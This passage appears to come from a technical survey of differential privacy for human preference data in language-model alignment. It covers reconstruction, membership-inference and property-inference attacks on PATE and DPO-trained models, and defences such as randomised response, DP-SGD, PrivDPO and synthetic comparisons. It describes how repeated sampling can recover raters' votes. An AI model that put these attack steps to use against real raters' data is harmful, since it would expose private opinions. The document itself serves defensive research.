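The exponential mechanism protects a rater by drawing the winner at random, but the votes determine the odds of the draw. One draw reveals little about those odds, but anyone who sees many fresh draws from the same votes can estimate the odds and work out the votes from them.

### From odds to votes

When each rater has one vote, the mechanism's formula gives

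log(Pr[A]/Pr[B]) = (ε/2) × (A's votes − B's votes).

An observer who knows ε can count how often each response wins, take the logarithm of the ratio and multiply it by 2/ε. The result is an estimate of A's lead in votes. If A wins N_A times and B wins N_B times, the standard error of the estimate (the typical size of its error) is about

(2/ε) × √(1/N_A + 1/N_B).

Suppose a developer makes 10,000 draws from the 45/35/20 panel at ε = 0.5, perhaps by drawing a new label each time a training program reads the prompt. A wins about 9,225 times and B about 757 times. The logarithm of the ratio of A's wins to B's is 2.5, which gives a lead of 10 votes with a standard error of about 0.15. C wins only about 18 times, so the estimate of A's 25-vote lead over C has a larger standard error of about one vote. Since the votes add up to 100, the developer can reconstruct the whole tally from these two leads.

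If one of A's supporters had voted for B, the lead would be 8 and B would win about 1,189 of the 10,000 draws. An observer who knows the other 99 votes can therefore tell how the last rater voted. Fewer draws are often enough. If the observer initially thinks the rater was equally likely to have voted for A or B, a guess based on 100 draws is right about 77 percent of the time. This rises to about 95 percent with 500 draws and about 99 percent with 1,000.

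A label that the developer draws once and stores does not have this weakness. Reading it 10,000 times gives the same response each time, so the observer learns nothing more after the first reading.

A chatbot trained with a KL penalty does make fresh draws. If the reference model is public, an attacker can subtract its log-odds for two responses from the chatbot's and multiply by η to recover the difference in reward. In the earlier example with 1,000 raters and η = 0.1, changing one rating from 0 to 1 moves the log-odds by only 0.01. If the chatbot gives two responses equally often and no others, the attacker needs about 430,000 samples to tell a rating of 0 from a rating of 1 with 95 percent accuracy. Long texts almost never repeat word for word, so the attacker would have to choose a question with a short answer.

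### The attack on PATE

Wang, Schuster and colleagues (2022), in *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth*, carried out this kind of attack on PATE, in which models trained on separate groups of records vote on labels. They used the votes that 250 teachers had cast in an earlier experiment on handwritten digits and house numbers. From each data set they took 15 examples, five each with high, medium and low agreement among the teachers. The attack on one example has three steps:

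1. Submit the same image many times and record how often PATE returns each of the ten possible labels.
2. Search for a set of vote counts that would produce those frequencies, given the known amount of Gaussian noise. The search starts from zero votes for every label and adjusts the counts step by step until the predicted frequencies match the observed ones.
3. Add the same number to every count so that the total is 250. The frequencies depend only on differences between counts, so they cannot reveal the total.

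The attacker stopped when the queries had used up PATE's usual privacy budget, an ε of 1.97 for the digits and 4.96 for the house numbers. On average, the reconstructed counts assigned about 27 of the 250 digit votes (11 percent) and about 12 of the 250 house-number votes (5 percent) to the wrong label.

These error rates are low partly because the teachers often agreed. For five of the house-number examples, all 250 voted the same way. Given the vote counts listed in the paper, an attacker who assumed that every teacher voted for the winning label would have misplaced 28 percent of the digit votes and 11 percent of the house-number votes. The attack reduced the error by more than half on both data sets, which is a real gain, but a smaller one than the error rates alone suggest.

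Wang and colleagues also gave the attacker a fixed 10,000 queries and varied the standard deviation of the noise from 40 to 100 votes. More noise made the reconstruction more accurate, and in many cases it also lowered the privacy loss that PATE recorded. They explain that with little noise, the label with the most votes is returned so often that the attacker learns little about the others. With no noise, every query returns the same label, and the attacker learns only which one won. Noise makes the other labels win sometimes, and the attacker can infer their vote counts from how often they win.

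### When more noise helps the attacker

The exponential mechanism shows the same effect, but only to a limited extent. The table gives the results of 10,000 draws from the 45/35/20 panel.

| ε | Expected wins for B | Standard error of A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,204 | 0.45 votes |
| 0.5 | 757 | 0.15 votes |
| 1 | 67 | 0.25 votes |
| 2 | 0.45 | usually no estimate |

Lowering ε from 2 to 0.5 adds noise and makes the tally easier to reconstruct. Lowering it further to 0.1 makes reconstruction harder, because a lead of 10 votes then barely shifts the odds from even. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested extreme amounts of noise on one example. The reconstruction error was highest with almost no noise, fell as they added some, and rose moderately when the standard deviation reached 400.

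For two responses and a fixed number of draws, the standard error is smallest when ε is about 4.8 divided by the lead. With a lead of 10 votes, the best ε for the attacker is 0.48, so the value in this example is almost ideal. With a lead of 150 votes, which is more typical of PATE's teachers, the best ε is 0.032. The exponential mechanism then behaves as if it added noise with a standard deviation of about 80 votes to each count. Wang and colleagues tested a range that includes this noise level, which may explain why more noise helped their attacker.

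A developer can't protect raters by choosing a large ε so that the runner-up almost never appears. At ε = 2, B never wins in about 64 percent of runs of 10,000 draws. But if one rater switched from A to B, B would win about seven times as often. An observer who knows the other 99 votes and sees whether B wins at least twice can guess the last vote correctly about 89 percent of the time. If A's lead were one vote instead of ten, B would win often and the observer could measure the lead almost exactly.

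### Why the attack broke no guarantee

Limiting the total ε protects individual votes, even when it leaves the split visible. Suppose 1,000 raters choose between two responses, A leads by 100 votes, and the developer makes draws at ε = 0.01 each until the total ε reaches 2, with δ at one in a million. If the privacy loss is added up using the exponential mechanism's own ρ, this allows about 5,400 draws. An attacker can then estimate the lead with a standard error of about 6 votes, which is precise enough to show clearly that the panel favoured A. But one rater's switch moves the lead by only 2 votes, so even an attacker who knows the other 999 votes would guess the last one correctly only about 57 percent of the time.

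Wang and colleagues likewise say that their attack does not violate differential privacy, which protects the people whose records trained the teachers. PATE's guarantee allows an attacker to learn the vote counts as long as the counts reveal little about any one training record. Their attack instead puts at risk the person whose data the attacker submits as a query.

The researchers illustrate the risk with 250 models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They removed the education columns before training, then guessed that a person had a PhD whenever fewer than 75 percent of the models agreed on that person's income. On a test set with equal numbers of people with and without PhDs, 75 percent of the people this rule picked out had one. Only about 1 percent of the people in the original data set had PhDs, so the models were trained on few similar people and their predictions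 for this group agreed less often. In the full population, the same rule would mostly pick out people without PhDs.

When the raters are human, the vote counts describe the opinions of the people the developer wants to protect. A 45/35/20 split shows how a panel leans without identifying anyone's vote, but a unanimous tally reveals every vote, even to an observer who knew none of them beforehand. If 12 nurses on one ward all prefer the response that advises reporting a senior doctor, an exact tally shows that doctor how each of them voted. Repeated draws without a limit on the total ε would eventually reveal such a tally.

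Wang and colleagues consider storing answers as a defence for PATE. An attacker could get around this by changing the image slightly, so that PATE treats it as a new query and collects the teachers' votes again. Storage also fails in versions of PATE that keep the queries secret or have no central server. Human votes are easier to protect by storage because they exist only for the prompts that the raters saw. The developer can draw one label for each prompt and use it for every rewording, since a new draw for each rewording would let the attack work again.

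### Whether a comparison was in the training data

Most preference training uses no formal privacy protection, so attackers can use more direct methods than counting winners. In membership inference, an attacker tries to determine whether a model's training data included a particular item. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tested such attacks on preference data, using models that are now several generations old.

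Their attack on a whole comparison calculates

π(y_w)/π0(y_w) − π(y_l)/π0(y_l),

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one, as in the DPO loss. A high value means that training raised the probability of the preferred response by a larger factor than that of the rejected one. The attacker takes this as evidence that the model trained on the comparison.

Feng and colleagues measured the attack's success with AUROC, the chance that the attack scores a randomly chosen training comparison higher than a randomly chosen one from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. They compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that trains the policy on the scores of a separate reward model. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B.

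| Data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange answers | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Film reviews | 0.56 | 0.51 |

DPO trains the language model on the comparisons, so the model can memorise them, whereas PPO trains only the reward model on them. Feng and colleagues also argue mathematically that DPO overfits more, but their argument leaves out the KL penalty, so their measurements are better evidence. On Stack Exchange, PPO gave this protection without lowering quality, since its responses earned higher average rewards than DPO's.

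The film-review task was to write positive text. Within the first fifth of one pass through the data, Mistral-7B could tell preferred from rejected responses more than 90 percent of the time. A model that can apply a simple rule, such as preferring positive text, has little need to memorise examples. The smallest GPT-2 model was more vulnerable on the same task, with an AUROC of 0.77.

The attacker needs the probabilities that the trained model and a reference model give to the responses, which is realistic when the models' weights are public. The attacker doesn't need the exact reference model. Using the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model as the reference for the 7-billion-parameter version still gave an AUROC of 0.88 on Stack Exchange.

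AUROC can also be high if the training comparisons and the others come from different kinds of text. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) guards against this in a membership test of Gemma 2 2B-IT, another model trained with DPO. The test uses equal numbers of comparisons from inside and outside the training data and matches their sources where possible. It also counts a comparison as training data only if one of the 100 training steps used it.

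An attacker who knows that a comparison was in the training data still needs other information, such as a list of who worked on which prompts, to identify the rater who judged it. If users wrote the prompts, finding a prompt in the training data can reveal that its author participated and what they asked about. Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, therefore object to protecting only the labels.

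### How a rater voted

Jiang and colleagues tested whether an attacker who knows the prompt and both responses can find out which one the rater preferred. Their attacker uses the trained model to score the two responses and guesses that the rater preferred the higher-scoring one.

Most people prefer a clear summary to a confused one, so an attacker could often guess a vote without the trained model, and a correct guess doesn't prove that the vote leaked. Jiang and colleagues therefore measure how much more accurate the attacker is with the trained model than with the original. They then subtract the gain on new comparisons, which reflects what the model has learned about preferences in general, from the gain on training comparisons. If accuracy rises from 55 to 75 percent on training comparisons and from 55 to 65 percent on new ones, the gains are 20 and 10 points, so the memorisation advantage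 is 10 points.

They measured this advantage after training on each comparison only once. The private methods, including randomised response, used ε = 0.5 for each comparison.

| Data set | Ordinary DPO | Private methods |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH (conversations) | 9.76 points | 0.01 to 0.21 |
| TL;DR (summaries) | 7.36 points | 0.18 to 0.55 |
| UltraFeedback (conversations) | 9.58 points | 0.06 to 0.87 |

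Ordinary DPO therefore leaked information about individual votes, and private training removed nearly all of the leak that this attack could detect. Jiang and colleagues describe the attack as a simple check, and a stronger attack might find more. An average can also hide a few votes that the model memorised almost completely.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) explain in *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?* why an attacker's overall accuracy is a poor measure of privacy. They examined an image classifier trained with label privacy at ε = 0.1. An attacker who used it to guess the private training labels was right 86.9 percent of the time. But the classifier was right 87.6 percent of the time on images it had never seen, so the attacker had learned how to recognise the objects, not which labels were in the training data.

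They prove that no value of ε above zero can limit an attacker's overall accuracy, because the labels may be perfectly predictable from public information. Label privacy limits only the advantage over the best guess that anyone could make without the training labels. With δ = 0, that advantage is at most

1 − 2/(1 + e^ε).

This limit is 5 percentage points at ε = 0.1, 24 points at ε = 0.5 and 46 points at ε = 1. At ε = 8 it is 99.9 points, which is no real limit. Jiang and colleagues found advantages far below 24 points at ε = 0.5, although they measured them against a different baseline.

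Wu and colleagues tested their attacker on records of whether people clicked on advertisements. It guessed almost 97 percent of the labels correctly, but one label was far more common than the other, so an attacker could reach high accuracy without learning anything about individual people. The attacker's advantage was negative at moderate values of ε, meaning that it did worse than someone who relied on general patterns alone.

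### How a group leans

An attacker may care more about a group's opinions than any one member's. Qi and colleagues trained a model on the average World Values Survey answers of different regions, then tried to identify the region behind a given set of answers. Their attacker has the model's weights but not the training data. They report a high probability of identifying the region, but acknowledge that the attack does not identify individual respondents.

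The survey's results are public, so the attack reveals little that a reader could not look up. It would matter more for a private panel. If a company trained a model on its employees' views about trade unions, a manager who recovered the average answers could learn which office was most likely to organise.

Attackers can also learn about a group from a model's ordinary output. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, studied models trained on conversations between patients and doctors. In one attack, the attacker gives the model an opening such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", collects many continuations and uses the share that describe female patients to estimate the share in the training data. In a second attack, the attacker trains other models on data with known shares of female patients and measures how the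 share affects the words in their output. The attacker then uses this relationship to estimate the share in the target model's training data from the words in its output.

The counting attack worked well when the model had learned to write both sides of the conversation. The word-frequency attack was particularly effective when the model had learned only the doctor's replies and the patient's question revealed the property more clearly than the reply. Neither attack targets a particular patient. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) note in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* that differential privacy gives only limited protection against this kind of inference.

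Specialists disagree about whether such inferences breach privacy. In 2021, Kenny and colleagues used US census data to predict voters' ethnicity from their surnames and addresses. They found that the predictions were about as accurate after the Census Bureau applied differential privacy, and took this as a sign that the protection was incomplete. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021) that the predictions reflect a relationship between names, places and ethnicity in the whole population. If a voter moves across the country, the prediction may change even though the voter's ethnicity has not. By contrast, Wang and colleagues argue that an attack can violate people's reasonable expectations of privacy without breaking the formal guarantee.

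Both positions are consistent with the mathematics, since differential privacy is not meant to keep a group's opinions secret. But a promise that "your answers are private" may lead members of a small minority to expect that their group's opinions will also stay secret. Before they vote, the developer should tell them that the model's answers may reveal how their group leans.

In a 2026 paper, Huang and colleagues propose hiding a group's characteristics with further preference training. If the share of female patients in the model's responses is higher than a publicly available statistic, the developer marks responses about men as preferred and trains until the share matches that statistic. This can work for a property that has little to do with the model's task, such as the patients' sex. It doesn't suit raters' opinions, because the developer wants the model to learn the group's preference.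 To hide how one office or congregation leans, a developer can instead pool its votes with those of many other groups before training, so that the model reflects only their combined preference.

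## Adding the noise to votes, gradients or synthetic data instead

Drawing a label once and storing it stops repeated answers from revealing the votes. But the draw works well only when many people judge the same prompt, and the raters must trust the developer with their true votes. Many preference data sets have too few raters per prompt. Anthropic-HH, for example, a widely used collection of about 161,000 conversations, records only one preference for each pair of responses.

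Other methods add noise elsewhere. In randomised response, each rater's device flips the vote with a known probability. DP-SGD adds noise to each model update during training. PrivDPO, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in August 2026, multiplies each comparison's DPO loss by a random number. DPPrefSyn, a 2026 method by Gao and Yang, uses privately trained reward models to produce artificial comparisons.

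### Who sees the true votes

| Method | Where the noise goes | Who sees the true votes | What the guarantee hides | What the developer can release or reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response | Each vote | Only the rater | The vote | The flipped votes and anything trained on them |
| Exponential mechanism | The choice of a winner | The developer | The vote | The stored labels and anything trained on them |
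| PrivDPO | The training loss | The developer | The vote | The trained model |
| DP-SGD | The model's updates | The developer | The prompt, the responses and the vote | The trained model |
| DPPrefSyn | The clusters and reward models | The developer | The prompt, the responses and the vote | The artificial comparisons and anything trained on them |

Only randomised response protects raters from the developer's own staff and from intruders on its servers. The last column matters to a developer who expects to train more than one model. Each new model adds to the total ε under PrivDPO and DP-SGD, which go back to the true votes every time, but not under the other three methods.

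### Correcting for flipped votes

If a developer trains on flipped votes as though they were true, the model will underestimate how strongly people agree. Suppose 90 percent of raters prefer response A to response B. At ε = 1 the device leaves 73.1 percent of votes unchanged, so about 68.5 percent of the reports favour A. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these reports would still put A's reward above B's, but by 0.78 instead of the true 2.20.

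The developer knows the flip rate and can correct for it in two ways. One is to predict the reports instead of the votes. If the reward model gives the rater a probability p of preferring A, and the device keeps the vote with probability q, then the probability of a report for A is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). The developer then chooses the rewards that make the actual reports most probable.

The other way is to change the loss. Let L_A be the ordinary loss for a rater who preferred A, and L_B the loss for one who preferred B. For a report of A, the developer uses

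(q × L_A − (1 − q) × L_B) / (2q − 1),

and for a report of B, the same formula with A and B exchanged. At ε = 1, a report of A gives 1.58 L_A − 0.58 L_B. If the rater truly preferred A, the device reports A with probability q and B with probability 1 − q. Averaged over these two cases, the L_B terms cancel and exactly L_A remains. A single report can still push the model the wrong way, but the errors have no systematic direction.

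Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, reach the same loss by adjusting the reported vote. At ε = 1, they code a report of A as 1.58 instead of 1 and a report of B as −0.58 instead of 0. On average, the adjusted number equals the true vote.

### What flipping costs

In 2023, Chowdhury and colleagues worked out how much flipping harms a reward model that is a weighted sum of known features. They could prove that predicting the reports works only when ε is above a threshold. For rewards between −1 and 1 the threshold is 2, which rules out strong privacy. They therefore introduced a version of the corrected loss, which works at every ε. The extra error due to privacy is of order

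√d / ((e^ε − 1) × √n)

for d features and n comparisons. They also proved that, if the rewards are bounded, no method that sees only randomised votes can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

If raters trust the developer, the developer can add noise just once, to the function that the fitting procedure minimises. The error due to privacy then falls to order 1/(εn). With 10,000 comparisons and ε = 0.1, that is 0.001, compared with about 0.095 without that trust, ignoring constants and the number of features.

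Two analyses from 2025 extended this work from the reward model to the trained policy. Zhou and colleagues proved that when DPO uses flipped votes and the corrected loss, the shortfall in average reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. The best earlier proof gave only 1/n^(1/4). Halving the bound now takes four times as many comparisons, instead of 16 times as many. Their proof assumes a simplified language model whose log-probabilities depend on a weighted sum of known features.

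The other analysis, *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, measures the shortfall in the penalised objective, which gives the bound proportional to 1/((e^ε − 1)² × n) mentioned earlier. The square appears because the penalised objective curves like a hilltop around the best policy, so doubling the error in the rewards makes the shortfall four times as large. The paper also proves a matching lower bound for strong privacy, so no other way of using locally randomised votes would improve the dependence on ε or n in that case. Its method predicts the reports, and the guarantee holds for every ε above zero, without the threshold from 2023.

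The same analysis supports the earlier rule of thumb for rater budgets, that a noisy label is worth about (2q − 1)² exact ones. The researchers tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B with 38,821 comparisons from Anthropic-HH.

| ε | Votes kept | Worth in true comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 100 | 53.0% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | about 2,300 | 55.4% |
| 2 | 88.1% | about 22,500 | 60.7% |

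The model's win rate before preference training was 53.8 percent, so training at ε = 0.1 did not improve it. Ordinary DPO without privacy reached 70.4 percent. Flipping may explain only part of the gap between 60.7 and 70.4 percent, because the private method also used a different training algorithm, which the researchers did not run on unflipped votes.

### Tampering before or after the flip

Randomised response frees raters from trusting the developer, but the developer then has to trust the raters' devices. Zhou and colleagues compare an attacker who changes a fraction α of the votes before the devices flip them with one who changes the same fraction of the reports afterwards. When the comparisons cover every direction in which responses can differ, tampering before the flip adds an error proportional to α. Tampering afterwards adds an error larger by a factor of

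(e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1).

This factor is 2.2 at ε = 1, 4.1 at ε = 0.5 and 20 at ε = 0.1. It comes from the correction, which magnifies every report to make up for the flips. At ε = 0.5, an honest supporter of A adds one vote for A on average, while a rater who bypasses the device's random flip and always sends "A" adds 2.5. At ε = 0.1, the dishonest rater adds 10.5. Stronger privacy therefore gives dishonest raters more influence, and the developer cannot catch them by looking at individual reports, because an honest device could have sent any of those reports.

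These results are upper bounds on the error. Zhou and colleagues believe the factor is exact when the comparisons cover every direction, but suspect its square root would be enough otherwise. They also found that tampering after the flip did more damage in experiments with GPT-2-large, which does not fit their simplified assumptions.

If the developer collects true votes and adds the noise later, raters can tamper with the votes only before that step. The developer's servers then have to be secure, but a dishonest rater cannot send a magnified report.

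### Noise in every update

DP-SGD clips each comparison's gradient and adds noise. Because the gradient depends on the prompt and both responses as well as the vote, this protects the whole comparison. Private prompts need that protection, but it is wasteful when the text is public.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with DP-SGD at ε = 16, a very weak guarantee. They clipped each gradient to a length of at most 1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.37 to each of the model's roughly 3 billion weights. Altogether, the noise has a length of about 20,000, while the 64 clipped gradients in a batch add up to a length of at most 64. Most of this noise points in directions that have little to do with preferences, and in any one direction it is typically only 0.37. Even so, the trained model ranked 55 percent of held-out comparisons correctly, compared with 64 percent without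 privacy.

Training also took six times as long as ordinary DPO, because the software had to handle every comparison's gradient separately. It used more than 80 gigabytes of memory on each processor, and larger models did not fit.

Gao and Yang's experiments suggest that better settings can avoid much of this loss. Jiang and colleagues tried four clipping lengths but kept the learning rate of ordinary DPO. Gao and Yang searched for a suitable learning rate and chose one 20 times as high for the DPO stage. On the same data set, with the similar-sized Pythia-2.8B and ε = 2, their private DPO raised the model's win rate by 5.5 points, compared with 6.7 points without privacy. Gao and Yang also used ghost clipping, which finds each gradient's length without storing the gradient, on a model split across several processors. Jiang and colleagues had described such splitting as incompatible with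 DP-SGD.

Tuning did not always solve the problem. When Gao and Yang trained Llama-3-8B on OpenAssistant conversations, DP-SGD at ε = 4 lowered the win rate from 59.1 to 45.8 percent.

### PrivDPO

PrivDPO relies on a vote having a very limited effect on the DPO gradient. For a prompt with responses A and B, let v be the direction of weight change that most quickly raises A's log-probability relative to B's. Anyone with the model and the text can calculate v without knowing the vote. Let ψ be the probability that the rater prefers B, according to the current model read as a Bradley–Terry model.

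DPO moves the weights along v by an amount proportional to ψ if the rater voted for A, and in the opposite direction by an amount proportional to 1 − ψ if the rater voted for B. Before scaling, the two possible steps along v are therefore ψ and ψ − 1, which always differ by 1. The vote changes nothing else in the gradient, even in a model with billions of weights, so the noise only needs to hide which of the two steps was taken.

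For a vote for A, PrivDPO replaces ψ with

- ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), or
- ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability 1/(e^ε + 1).

It uses the same two numbers for a vote for B but swaps their probabilities. Each number is then e^ε times as likely under one vote as under the other, the largest ratio the privacy guarantee allows. The average is ψ when the vote is for A and ψ − 1 when it is for B, so the noise adds no bias.

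Suppose ε = 1 and ψ = 0.4. A vote for A then produces a push of 0.98 with probability 73.1 percent and −1.18 with probability 26.9 percent, for an average of 0.4. The negative pushes move the model the wrong way, but much of this noise cancels across a batch of 64 comparisons.

Multiplying a comparison's loss by a constant multiplies its gradient by the same constant, so the developer doesn't have to calculate v or handle any gradient separately. In the example, the software multiplies the loss by 0.98/0.4 = 2.45 or by −1.18/0.4 = −2.95 and then trains as usual. Jiang and colleagues found that this added negligible training time.

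The stage before DPO can also leak the votes, because developers usually use it to train the model to imitate the responses that raters preferred. Jiang and colleagues instead train the model to imitate both responses equally, so this stage doesn't use the votes.

### Results from 3 to 32 billion parameters

Jiang and colleagues compared PrivDPO with training on flipped votes for four sizes of Qwen2.5, using Anthropic-HH and ε = 0.5. They measured accuracy as the share of held-out comparisons in which training had raised the preferred response's probability by a larger factor than the rejected one's, so guessing would score 50 percent.

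| Parameters | Flipped votes, ordinary loss | PrivDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 58.6% | 59.4% |
| 7 billion | 58.9% | 63.2% |
| 14 billion | 59.1% | 65.6% |
| 32 billion | 55.5% | 65.2% |

The 3-billion-parameter model reached 64.8 percent without privacy and 63.6 percent with PrivDPO at ε = 1, so most of the loss had disappeared. The comparison of model sizes doesn't include non-private results for the three larger models, so it doesn't show how much accuracy they lost to privacy.

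GPT-4.1 also compared responses from the smallest models at ε = 0.5. It preferred PrivDPO's responses to ordinary DPO's 48.7 percent of the time for Qwen2.5-3B, 42.7 percent for Llama-3.2-3B and 40.2 percent for Pythia-2.8B. If the two methods were equally good, PrivDPO would win half the time.

The baseline's fall to 55.5 percent at 32 billion parameters is hard to explain. Uncorrected flipping weakens preferences but should not reverse them, and the smaller models did better on the same kind of votes. Most of the results come from a single run, although Jiang and colleagues report that accuracy varied by only about 1 percent in preliminary repeats.

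The guarantee covers each comparison separately rather than everything a rater contributes. Someone who judged 20 pairs at ε = 0.5 has a total ε of 10 under basic composition, which permits a probability ratio of about 22,000. Jiang and colleagues leave rater-level privacy to future work. The guarantee also assumes that training uses each comparison once. Three passes through the data with fresh noise would raise ε for each comparison from 0.5 to 1.5.

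### The same method under another name

PrivDPO turns out to be randomised response with the corrected loss. In the corrected formula for a report of A, L_A pushes the model along v by ψ and L_B pushes it by ψ − 1. The total push is

(q × ψ + (1 − q) × (1 − ψ)) / (2q − 1) = ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1),

which is the first of PrivDPO's two numbers. A report of B gives the other number in the same way, and the probabilities match too. Over one pass through the data, flipping each vote and correcting the loss therefore produces the same random updates as PrivDPO. Jiang and colleagues write that simple post-processing of flipped votes cannot remove the bias, but the corrected loss does so. Zhou and colleagues note that applying this correction to DPO gives a method called rDPO, which other researchers had proposed in 2024.

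This equivalence means the raters' devices can flip the votes, so nobody has to trust the developer, and the accuracy still matches PrivDPO's. The developer can also store the flipped votes and train any number of models on them, for any number of passes, while ε stays at 0.5 for each comparison. It loses both advantages if it draws fresh noise inside the training program instead.

The baseline in the experiments used flipped votes without correcting the loss, so PrivDPO's lead over it measures the value of the correction. This lead is good evidence that corrected flipping works on models with up to 32 billion parameters, which could not be established from the theory because it covers only simplified models.

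### Making artificial comparisons

DPPrefSyn is meant for data in which the prompts are as sensitive as the votes. It never trains the final model on a real comparison. Instead it learns what people prefer and applies those preferences to new text, in three steps:

1. **Cluster the comparisons.** A public model turns each prompt and response into a list of about 1,000 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting the rejected response's list from the preferred one's gives a direction of preference. DPPrefSyn uses one private procedure to reduce this direction to 20 numbers and another to sort the comparisons into five clusters with similar directions.
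2. **Train a reward model for each cluster.** Each reward model is a weighted sum of the 20 numbers, trained with DP-SGD. With only 20 weights instead of billions, the noise does much less harm.
3. **Build new pairs.** For each public prompt, a language model writes five responses. DPPrefSyn picks a cluster at random, favouring larger clusters, and uses its reward model to score the responses. The highest-scoring one becomes the preferred response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response, unless their scores are too close.

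The clusters allow for people who want different things. Gao and Yang tested this with simulated raters, some preferring answers a schoolchild could follow and others preferring answers for specialists. One cluster consisted almost entirely of the first group and another of the second. They ran this test without privacy noise, so it doesn't show how well the private clustering separates people.

For a total ε of 2, DPPrefSyn uses 0.25 for reducing the directions, 0.25 for clustering and 1.5 for the reward models. This accounting has two weak points. First, the published algorithm counts the comparisons in each cluster exactly, and the privacy proof includes no ε for these counts. Adding noise to them would cause little loss of accuracy, because one comparison changes a count by only one and the clusters contain thousands. Second, the proof assumes that changing one comparison affects only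 one cluster. But reversing a vote reverses its direction of preference, which can move the comparison into another cluster and so affect two reward models. In the worst case, the 1.5 would have to be counted twice.

### Where the higher win rate comes from

Gao and Yang trained Pythia-2.8B on artificial comparisons based on Anthropic-HH. At ε = 2, GPT-4o preferred the model's responses 56.5 percent of the time over those that human raters had chosen. Fine-tuning on the real data gave 37.0 percent. That baseline was also private, with DP-SGD at ε = 2 in both training stages, and each stage used only half of the comparisons.

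| Training stage | Real data, ε = 2 | Real data, no privacy | Artificial data, ε = 2 | Artificial data, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitating preferred responses | 31.5% | 32.0% | 55.2% | 56.0% |
| After DPO as well | 37.0% | 38.7% | 56.5% | 57.5% |

The synthetic data is ahead by 19.5 points at ε = 2 and by 18.8 points without privacy protection. Handling the noise better can therefore account for less than one point of that lead.

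Most of the rest probably comes from the responses. In the artificial data, LLaMA-7B-chat wrote the text that Pythia learned to imitate. Imitation alone took Pythia from 12.1 to 55.2 percent, and DPO added only 1.3 points. Some of the gain from imitation is due to the private reward models, which selected which of the five responses Pythia would imitate.

Gao and Yang tested this explanation on OpenAssistant at ε = 4, where DPPrefSyn scored 11.9 percent and the baseline 6.1 percent. When the baseline used responses from the same chat model as DPPrefSyn, its score rose to 9.5 percent, which closed about three fifths of the gap. In a separate test, DPPrefSyn used the OpenAssistant prompts instead of its larger public set, and its score fell to 10.4 percent. With the same prompts and chat model, DPPrefSyn leads by 0.9 points, about as much as the results varied between runs.

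The choice of chat model can even decide which method wins. These are the win rates on OpenAssistant at ε = 4.

| Model being trained | Real data with DP-SGD | Artificial data written by Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Artificial data written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 54.9% | 86.5% | 51.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 30.1% | 36.2% | 36.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.8% | 60.3% | 42.3% |

Artificial data did worse than DP-SGD for two of the three models when Llama wrote the responses. A developer who already has a strong chat model could get much of the benefit by imitating it, without any raters. To find out what the raters' votes add, researchers would have to replace the private reward models with random choices or with a reward model trained on public data. Gao and Yang did not report such a test.

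Artificial data resisted membership inference even when DPPrefSyn added no noise. For Qwen-3-4B, the attack's AUROC was 0.74 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.70 after DP-SGD at ε = 4. With artificial data it was about 0.51, close to guessing, with or without noise. The attack looks for signs that a model trained on a particular comparison, and this model did not train on the original comparisons. The attack would miss anything that leaked through the reward models, so developers still need the noise for a privacy guarantee.

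### When to pool the votes

The exponential mechanism is the better choice when the developer can be trusted with the votes and many raters judge the same short list of responses. Suppose 100 raters split 60 to 40 between two responses and ε is 0.5. The exponential mechanism picks the majority's choice 99.3 percent of the time. If each rater's device sometimes flips the vote instead, at the same ε, the 100 reports carry about as much information as six true votes, and their majority matches the true one only about 69 percent of the time. Correcting the loss removes the bias but not the noise, so it doesn't help here.

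Pooling also has a greater advantage when the list of responses is longer. Chowdhury and colleagues extended randomised response to raters who pick the best of k responses, and their error bound grows in proportion to e^ε + k − 1. At ε = 1, going from two responses to ten multiplies the bound by 3.2, so the developer needs ten times as many judgements for the same accuracy. The same change raises the exponential mechanism's bound on the shortfall in votes by only 44 percent. A short list is still better in practice, because raters have to read every response, and more choices tend to split their votes and shrink the leader's margin.

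Corrected flipping is the better choice when only one rater judges each comparison. It also suits a developer whose votes are spread thinly over many thousands of prompts and who wants a reward model for responses that nobody has judged. If the developer is trusted and wants only the reward model, adding noise once to the fitting procedure is even more accurate. AUP-RLHF extends the protection to everything one rater contributed.

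A developer may well have both kinds of data, such as 50 contested prompts with 100 raters each and 50,000 everyday prompts with one rater each. It could draw a private label for each contested prompt and use corrected flipping for the rest, then train one model on both. The total ε for anyone who worked on both sets would include every judgement they gave.

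## Honest voting and minority views under private selection

A rater may misreport a preference to get a result they like better or to hide an opinion they want to keep secret. Huang and Kannan (2012) distinguish these two motives in *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare*. Differential privacy weakens the second motive directly, because it limits what anyone can learn about the vote. McSherry and Talwar (2007) argued that it also weakens the first, because people who can hardly change the result have little to gain by lying.

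### Why privacy discourages lying

The argument has three premises. The rater cares only about which response the mechanism picks. She gives each response a value of zero or more and judges a lottery over responses by its average value. Changing her vote changes each response's probability by a factor of at most e^ε, which is the privacy guarantee.

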